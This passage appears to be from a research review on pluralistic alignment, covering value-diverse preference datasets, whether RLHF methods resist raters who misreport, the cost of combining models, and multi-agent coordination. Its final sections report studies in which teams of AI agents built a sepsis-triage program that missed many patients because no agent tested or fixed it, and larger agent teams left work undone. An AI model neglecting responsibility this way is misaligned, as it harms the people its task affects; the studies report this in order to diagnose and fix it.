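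Developers usually build a preference dataset by sampling several answers independently from such models. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained at least one traditional answer. If traditional answers were equally likely for every request, about one answer in 25 would be traditional, and only about 8% of pairs would contrast a traditional answer with another kind. In the remaining pairs, even a devout rater has to choose based on something else, such as tone or length.

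To test the consequences, the researchers had GPT-4o play a rater who always prefers one of the four values, and trained Llama models on its choices. When the answers were sampled independently, fine-tuning barely moved the models towards the chosen value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" together, so that each could differ from the others. Models trained on these answers beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. DPO and GRPO both failed with the independently sampled answers and both worked with the answers written together, which is another reason not to treat the choice of algorithm as decisive.

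This method produced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see who disagrees and how much. However, a model still determines how the candidate answers differ. In tests on the everyday requests, 40% of the sets written this way had no traditional answer.

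The survey also helps explain the missing country effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the two value dimensions accounted for little of the difference between countries on everyday requests but much of the variation within each country. Recruiting from more countries may therefore add less diversity than recruiting more widely within each one.

### PLURAL's country models

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, start from people's stated values instead of a model's answers. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which includes interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. They gave a language model each respondent's answers to related survey questions, and it wrote a realistic request, a reply that fits those answers and a plausible reply that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs. The replies in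 each pair differ on the relevant value by design, but no respondent chose between them.

The researchers then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. People in three of those countries compared answers from their country's version with another model's, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They picked the answer they judged more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose the PLURAL model's answer.

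| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

The two results for Brazil and the overall lead over Community Alignment were not statistically significant. The study had 176 participants, mostly young and male, and used the 36 prompts on which an automated judge had found the largest differences between the models. People would probably see less difference on ordinary prompts. Asking what is "typical" also rewards a model for matching a national image, so a stereotyped answer could win. Agarwal and colleagues call the boundary between representation and stereotyping ambiguous.

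DPO moved each of the five models closer to its country, but the models remained much more alike than the countries are. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

If a respondent believes that men have more right to a job than women, the PLURAL dataset contains replies defending that belief. A model that represented these respondents faithfully would have to argue for unequal rights, a conflict that a toxicity score can miss. The researchers leave it to others to decide whether a model should do this. The trained models hardly moved towards their countries' positions on gender equality, possibly because Llama's existing safety training limited the change.

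## Raters who misreport their preferences

The earlier sections mostly assume that raters report their true preferences. But if ratings determine how a model behaves, a rater who knows this may get a better result by misreporting. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain this way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that recent pluralistic methods are not strategyproof, and that a strategyproof method can serve people very badly.

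### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three raters want a model to be cautious to different degrees: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on some scale. If the system takes the mean of honest reports, the result is 0.5. The third rater can get exactly what they want by reporting 1.7, because

(0.2 + 0.5 + 1.7) / 3 = 0.8

The first rater could then report −1.6 to bring the result down to 0.2, and the third would have to report 3.5 to undo that. Limiting reports to between 0 and 1 stops the escalation, but raters still have an incentive to misreport, since the third can move the result from 0.5 to 0.57 by reporting 1.

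The median would stay at 0.5 whether the third rater reported 0.8, 1.7 or 100. They could change it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move it further from what they want. The drawback is that the median doesn't depend on how far away the other raters' values are. If two raters want 0.2, the result is 0.2 whether the third wants 0.3 or 0.8.

Raters who only choose between answers can mislead too. Standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, and Hadfield-Menell (2023) points out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this gives raters a reason to misreport. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A beats B by 8 to 7. But if the two B supporters pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 and B wins.

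### How one labeller can change the policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a model in which each of k labellers makes n comparisons. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the weights differ between people. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they are noisy. A dishonest labeller chooses as if they had different weights. A method is strategyproof if honesty gives every labeller at least as much true reward as misreporting would, whatever the others do.

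The counterexample for MaxMin-RLHF has two labellers and two answers. Answer A scores 0.5 on each of two features, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature, and labeller 2 cares equally about both. Labeller 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature.

| | Rewards from A (labeller 1 / 2) | Rewards from B (labeller 1 / 2) | Max-min choice |
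|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.375 | A |
| Labeller 1 lies | 0 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.375 | B |

Labeller 1 raises their true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by appearing to get nothing from A. The example leaves out the KL penalty and makes the policy pick a single answer. If the policy could mix A and B, max-min would give B 57% of the time, and labeller 1 would still gain, with a true reward of 0.64.

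Maximising the average reward is no safer. Suppose ten labellers each get a reward of 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.001 from B. If the eleventh claims a reward of 1.1 from B, B wins, and the group's total reward falls from 1 to 0.001. The false report works because the ten care only mildly, so the largest reward that one person can report exceeds their combined reward. The numbers are mine, but Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same construction to prove that one strategic labeller can do almost unlimited damage.

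### Why strategyproof methods can perform badly

Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to misreport, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method performs at least k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, it might achieve only a tenth of the possible average reward, and adding labellers makes the bound worse.

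The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. If at least three candidates can win and the rule involves no chance, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an RLHF method into a voting rule by treating answers as candidates. Each labeller gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. The argument then runs as follows:

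1. When all labellers agree, a decent method must pick their first or second choice, since anything else is nearly worthless to everyone. Many different answers can therefore win.
2. If the method is also strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship.
3. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, when B would have given almost k.

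Randomness doesn't help, because a strategyproof lottery has to be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite but the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator picks their own favourite, which hardly anyone else likes, and with enough candidates the two-candidate rules will rarely include the shared second choice.

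This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how much a strategyproof method would lose with real raters. But the worst case is realistic. It involves a compromise that nobody ranks first but everybody likes almost as much as their favourite, which is what a mediator such as the Habermas Machine is meant to find.

### A median of reward models

To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and use the median. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable):

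1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Pick one plausible set of weights per labeller and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
3. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The main added assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Each feature then becomes a separate yes-or-no decision that depends only on the sign of the median weight. Labellers gain nothing by exaggerating, because those on the winning side already get the outcome they want and those on the losing side can't shift the median. The bad cases in the theorem break the independence assumption, because choosing one candidate means giving up all the others.

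With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most that a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features, provided that the labeller's comparisons cover the kinds of answers a policy might give. Labellers may still exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee on average reward. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, that guarantee limits the loss to

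√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

With 40 labellers, about as many as InstructGPT had, and ten features, the second term falls below 0.1 only when each labeller has made 1.6 million comparisons. A typical participant in Community Alignment made fewer than 100. The true loss may be far below the limit, but the method is supported by proofs, not by tests with language models.

A more basic problem is that the first term need not shrink as labellers are added. It shrinks only if the median approaches the mean, which requires opinion to be spread evenly around the mean, and the proof doesn't assume this. Suppose 80% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1. The policy with the highest average reward promotes the feature because the mean weight is 0.12, but the method suppresses it because the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. Disagreement between a large group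 with a mild preference and a small group with a strong one is a central case for pluralism, and here the method reliably follows the large group's preference.

### When RLHF becomes a vote

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) appears at first to contradict all this. It proves that ordinary RLHF on anonymous comparisons approaches a strategyproof voting rule when labellers choose without noise. Like the earlier work, it assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features.

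They first show that the trained model gives each person the same expected reward as a lottery that draws a random labeller for each question and follows that labeller's choice. If honest labellers always choose the answer they prefer, the only way to lie is to choose the other answer, which makes that answer more probable, so nobody gains by lying. If each labeller's chance of being drawn is the same for every question, the lottery is a random dictatorship.

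The difference lies in what a labeller can misreport. Bradley-Terry choices are noisy, and how often a labeller chooses an answer depends on how strongly they prefer it, so someone with a mild preference for A might choose it 70% of the time. By choosing A every time, that person adds 0.3/k to A's probability. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, exaggerating in this way always benefits the labeller. The labellers in the 2025 paper can exaggerate because they choose which reward function to imitate, including how strong its preferences are. Labellers who can change only which answer they choose can't do this.

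The two papers also agree that getting raters to report honestly can reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible welfare. This happens when a few people have a strong preference and the majority weakly prefers the opposite.

Noisy RLHF therefore also turns into the same lottery if all labellers exaggerate as much as they can. The model then loses the information about preference strength that Shirali and colleagues need to estimate average reward.

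In the Borda example, two raters gained just by choosing C over A because the developer there uses the trained model differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model faces the same pairs of answers as the labellers did and chooses between them with the fitted probabilities. Under that assumption, the lie would hurt the two raters whenever the model had to choose between A and C. A strongly optimised policy gives its top-scoring answer almost every time, so it rarely has to make that choice and the lie does them little harm. The August result is therefore weak reassurance about a chatbot trained with a small β.

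Wojtowicz and colleagues also used real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers to estimate how much welfare is lost by requiring strategyproofness. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in all four, and lost less where majorities were larger. These estimates depend on how well the fitted preferences describe people, and the preferences fitted to the trolley problems predicted only 60% of held-out choices. The choices were also noisy. In the kidney data, people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions.

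### Groups that look badly served

Max-min training gives a group more influence when its reward is low, so groups have a reason to look dissatisfied. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a related rule, which maximises average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They show that it is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the minimum as high as possible turns the rule into max-min. They don't analyse how people would respond to the rule, but anyone who can appear to fall below the minimum can presumably get extra weight.

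The MPO version of max-min fixes the arbitrary zero of each group's reward, but it doesn't remove this incentive. In the earlier two-answer example, it makes the policy split evenly between A and B. If the majority chose A 99% of the time instead of 90%, the policy would give A 66% of the time, and the majority's true loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.21. The minority could exaggerate its preference for B in the same way.

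APPA would be easier to exploit because each group scores the answers itself. A group with a record of 0.78 could subtract 0.18 from all its scores without changing how it ranks the answers. Its weight would eventually rise from 55% to 88% if the only other group had a record of 0.80.

These last two calculations are inferences from the formulas. The experiments on MaxMin-RLHF and APPA used simulated raters, who had no reason to lie.

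A method can also limit the gains from lying without eliminating them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that aims to represent groups in proportion to their size, and proves that a group can't use false reports to push the probability of its favourite answer above (its population share + 1)/2. For a group with 20% of the population, that limit is 60%, three times its share.

### Do raters do this in practice?

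None of these papers documents raters who deliberately misreported their preferences to steer a language model. A paid contractor among thousands has little reason to try, since one person's ratings barely affect the model and the contractor may never use it. The incentive is stronger for an organised group that knows how its ratings will count, such as a country in a federated system.

Manipulation would also be hard to recognise, because honest ratings are often unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who saw only the ratings could easily mistake honest but inconsistent raters for strategic ones, or the reverse.

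Developers could instead test the method itself. An and Du describe how researchers train neural networks to run auctions. The researchers search for each bidder's most profitable lie and penalise the network for what the bidder would gain from it. The same search could estimate how much a group would gain by lying to a preference-training system. But a weak search underestimates the gain, so a manipulable system can pass the test.

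Feedback can be manipulated even when every rater is honest, because whoever assigns the questions can exploit predictable differences between people. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated this with recorded judgements in *Feedback Gerrymandering*. Their algorithm used people's past ratings to decide who should judge which item, without changing how many items each person judged or how many people judged each item. In one test, 104 people each judged three chatbot answers. Choosing the assignments to produce more "unsafe" judgements raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged from 16% to 72%. On a second split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%.

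The effect was smaller but more consistent for ratings of hazards in road videos, where the algorithm could raise or lower the trained model's scores by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Using a rule that ignored past ratings to make some of the assignments brought the two resulting models closer together. A strategyproof method would not prevent this steering, because every rater in these simulations was already telling the truth.

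## What combining models costs and how it can fail

Representing groups with separate models or rewards costs more than training one model for everyone, and the cost grows with the number of groups. The expense is worthwhile only if the added models or rewards contribute views that a single model would have missed, and if those views remain in the final answer.

### Calls per question

In Modular Pluralism, all six community models generate comments on a question before the main model answers. The number of main-model calls depends on the mode.

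| System | Community model calls | Main model calls | Total | Steps that must happen in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton mode | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Steerable mode | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Distributional mode | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Single trained model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k communities, the three modes need k + 1, k + 2 and 2k model calls, respectively. The community models can write their comments at the same time, so a user's waiting time depends more on the number of sequential steps than on the number of calls.

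Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models with 7 billion parameters each add only 10.4% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter main model (6 × 7 / 405 = 0.104). This is a fair estimate of the community models' own computation, but it assumes that the main model's computation stays the same. In distributional mode, the main model runs six times instead of once. In Overton mode, it runs once but must also process six comments of up to 512 tokens each. Processing an input token takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating an output token, although it is faster. For a 50-token question and a 512-token answer, six full-length comments would multiply the main model's arithmetic by about 6.5.

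The estimate for steerable mode is even lower, at 1.7%, because it assumes that the system calls only the most suitable community model. But in the paper's method, the main model chooses among finished comments, so all six community models must write one first. Choosing a community model before it writes would take less computation, but the baseline that did this made ChatGPT worse at steering to a value.

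The relative overhead is also much larger when the main model is small. For its comparison with Modular Pluralism, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses a main model with 14 billion parameters and community models with a combined 42 billion. The whole system has seven times as many parameters as the largest OP-GRPO model, which answers in one call.

### Adding a missing community

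The extra calls make the system more flexible. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that any single model under-represents rare kinds of data, specialised skills and many of its users, and that further training is a poor remedy. Retraining a very large model is expensive, private and copyrighted texts should not be used for training, and learning one speciality can damage other abilities. Companies also have little commercial reason to serve small communities. With a collaborative system, a community could contribute its own model instead of waiting for a developer to act.

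Their evidence on skills is that different models led different leaderboards in November 2024. That evidence is now old, and it is weak evidence of whether several models represent people better than one does. They accept that a future method might fix the single model's problems, and that errors can spread when one model's output becomes another's input. Merging several models' weights into one model avoids the extra calls but makes each model's contribution harder to trace.

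By a rough calculation, retraining OP-GRPO's 8-billion-parameter model to add a community takes less compute than Modular Pluralism's extra calls if the model will answer more than about 90,000 questions. Suppose retraining repeats the warm-up on 16,000 examples and GRPO on 12,000 situations, with eight responses per situation and 1,000 tokens per example or response. (The numbers of responses and tokens are invented.) Counting generation, the KL penalty and the learning itself, this takes about as much compute as having the model process 530 million tokens. If every call also handles 1,000 tokens, Modular Pluralism with the 14-billion-parameter main model uses the equivalent of 6,000 more tokens per question than the single model.

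A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, so its developer would save computation by retraining. A researcher with a few thousand survey questions would do better with community models. The calculation leaves out the work of collecting the missing views and checking that retraining hasn't damaged anything else. It also doesn't apply to anyone whose main model is closed, since they can't retrain it. Community models remain usable when a newer main model replaces the old one, whereas a developer using OP-GRPO would have to repeat the training.

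### How large the tests are

The next table compares the main systems' largest tests.

| System | Largest model trained | Groups or views | What training involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 7B | Two groups | A reward model per group, then PPO |
| APPA | 3B | Countries, or American demographic groups | PPO on scores from each group |
| Calibrated ensemble | 8B (reward models only) | Eight reward functions, no named groups | Datasets of up to 263,256 answer pairs |
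| Modular Pluralism | 7B | Six communities by default | One pass through each community's texts |
| OP-GRPO | 8B | At least five views per question, no named groups | 16,000 examples, then 12,000 situations |
| MaD-RL | 4B | Five languages | Supervised warm-up, then reinforcement learning |
| Negotiation training | 14B | 25 pairs of personas | Eight negotiations per dilemma |
| Sparta Alignment | Ten 7B models | Ten kinds of training data | Eight rounds of 1,000 prompts |
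| Training on US and German ratings | 14B | One demographic group at a time, or everyone | DPO or GRPO on 27,375 ratings |

The published figures are too incomplete for a proper comparison of the computing power used by OP-GRPO and Modular Pluralism. The largest OP-GRPO run used eight Nvidia H100 processors, but the paper doesn't give how many hours it ran. The implementation details for Modular Pluralism include settings such as batch size and learning rate, but not processor hours.

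None of these systems trains a frontier-scale model. Modular Pluralism comes closest to using one, because its main model needs no training, but the largest main model of known size was Llama 2 70B, tested on a fifth of the data. The OP-GRPO experiments use GPT-5.4 only as a prompted baseline and a judge.

Results from the model sizes tested so far are hard to extrapolate to other sizes. Within the Llama 2 family, adding community models reduced the distance from countries' survey answers by 8.9% for the 7B model, 11.2% for the 13B and 18.6% for the 70B, which suggests that larger main models use the community models' comments better. But on VITAL's health questions, the same addition lowered the 70B model's value coverage. Model size made little difference to OP-GRPO's results on the ValuePrism test.

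### Ten raters per group

Money can pay for more computation, but small groups may simply not have enough raters. Suppose a developer describes people by five attributes, such as age, education, religion, region and income, with four levels each. That makes

4⁵ = 1,024 groups

Even if they are all the same size, 10,000 raters leave about ten per group. If half of a group holds some opinion, the standard error of its estimated share is

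√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16

so a 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 80%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 raters per group, or 102,400 in all. A sixth attribute with four levels would quadruple that number.

Real groups differ in size, which makes the problem worse. If one level of each of the five attributes covers a tenth of the population and the attributes are independent, only one person in 100,000 belongs to all five minorities. A sample of 10,000 would probably include nobody from that group, and weighting can't represent people who aren't in the sample. Asking each rater more questions doesn't solve this either, because the answers add information only about that rater.

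Methods that protect the worst-off group are especially vulnerable to this noise. If all 1,024 groups were evenly split on a question, the chance that a group's ten raters would all say no is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. On average, one group would look unanimously opposed and another unanimously in favour. A max-min rule could then prioritise a group whose distinctive view is an accident of sampling.

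The usual remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average:

estimate = w × group's observed share + (1 − w) × overall share

w = V / (V + 0.25/n)

V is the variance of the true shares between groups, n is the number of raters in the group, and 0.25/n is the sampling variance when opinion is near 50%. If true shares typically differ from an overall share of 50% by 10 points, V is 0.01. With ten raters, w is about 0.29. Using this value cuts the typical error from 16 points to about 8.

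Pooling makes estimates less accurate for groups with unusual opinions. If 90% of a group holds the view, its pooled estimate will be about 61% on average, which is 29 points too low. An estimate from the group's own ten raters would typically be off by only 9 or 10 points, so pooling triples the error for this group while halving it for groups in general. These are often the groups whose views a pluralistic system is supposed to stop averaging away.

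A developer can also pool by attribute, estimating one effect for each age band, each religion and so on. Five attributes with four levels each require 16 estimates instead of 1,024, and each level has about 2,500 raters. But this assumes the effects are additive. If young religious people hold a view that neither young people nor religious people hold in general, the model will miss it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise researchers to state their pooling assumptions, report the size of each group and test the model on combinations of attributes it has not seen. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree, to check whether the model stereotypes people by predicting differences that don't exist.

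### Do different models give different answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that an ensemble of models may lack real diversity if its members share training data and methods. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 language models, then used text embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

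These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but they are a poor baseline because they don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for different models, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the earlier study's threshold for strong convergence. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

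But not all of it does, since pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave 15 newer models the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, partly because neither study collected human answers for comparison.

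Metaphors and advertisements are also only loosely related to values. Arguments for and against the car ban might use much the same words and so score as similar. Two results from earlier sections are more relevant, but they differ on how much combining models helps. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models together covered only 41% of people's value preferences on everyday requests. On OvertonBench, however, eight models together covered 69% of opinion groups, while no single model covered much more than 40%. Some of that increase is probably noise, since eight attempts give a generous rater more chances to award a high score.

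A small calculation shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose each model mentions a certain minority view in 30% of its answers. If six models decide independently, at least one will mention it

1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%

of the time. Now suppose that on 70% of questions their shared training leads all six to make the same choice, and that they choose independently only on the rest. The figure falls to

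0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 47%

Sixty such models would reach only 51%. Adding more models will not supply a view that is missing from their shared training. Averaging the answers of similar models can also mislead, because six copies of one opinion look like a consensus.

The evidence on the number and diversity of models is consistent with this, although it mostly concerns skills rather than values. In the Sparta experiments, ten different models outperformed ten copies of the best one. A 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, cited in *Worse Together* (discussed below), found that a single agent often matches a workflow built from identical agents. Neither result shows how many models a system needs to represent a population's values. Before adding a seventh community model, a developer should check whether its outputs contain anything missing from those of the other six.

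### When nobody checks the whole

Models that act together can fail even when each behaves well alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* by comparing single Claude agents with teams of the same model.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data provided. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer handled one part of the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points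 for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a team on a given task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This is good evidence for the explanation, though the behaviours weren't assigned at random and another language model identified them from transcripts. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained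 part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it.

### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person, which more closely resembles communities with different values. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that serves everybody, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows results for teams whose agents could send messages, with Claude Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

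| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% |

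In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of completed team episodes, the agent that placed the order was sent the request, but often too late. It had the request in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of those episodes.

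Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Having a leader helped with the computing budget but not with group orders, where blocking an order until the agent had read its messages worked better. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

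### What this means for representing values

Neither study tests a system built to represent values. Modular Pluralism avoids some of these failures because its community models don't compete for a resource or wait for one another to act, and its main model writes the answer alone, much like a coordinator.

A multi-model system can still fail in a similar way when it turns information into a decision. On VITAL, for example, ChatGPT's answers left out most of the values in the comments, and no component was responsible for checking that the answer treated every community fairly. A developer could add a final check, similar to the safety lead, that compares the answer with each comment and restores what is missing. *Aligning AI Teams* offers some reason to try this, but the check would need to be tested separately with members of the communities.

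The studies apply more directly to agents that bargain or spend money on behalf of communities. A community with its own agent isn't necessarily well represented. In *Worse Together*, the coordinator, which received everyone's request in full, served the person with the unusual request better than a team that included that person's own agent. But a developer who wants to represent a religious minority may not know what its members would ask for, and community models are meant to supply that information.

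Both studies also define a good outcome in advance. The computing task gives each job a value and adds the values up, so a coordinator can score well by sacrificing one person's work for another's. The sepsis task uses the single agent's balance between lives and costs as the standard for teams. When communities disagree about that balance, a coordinator may carry out a decision more competently than a team, but someone still has to decide whose priorities it should follow.
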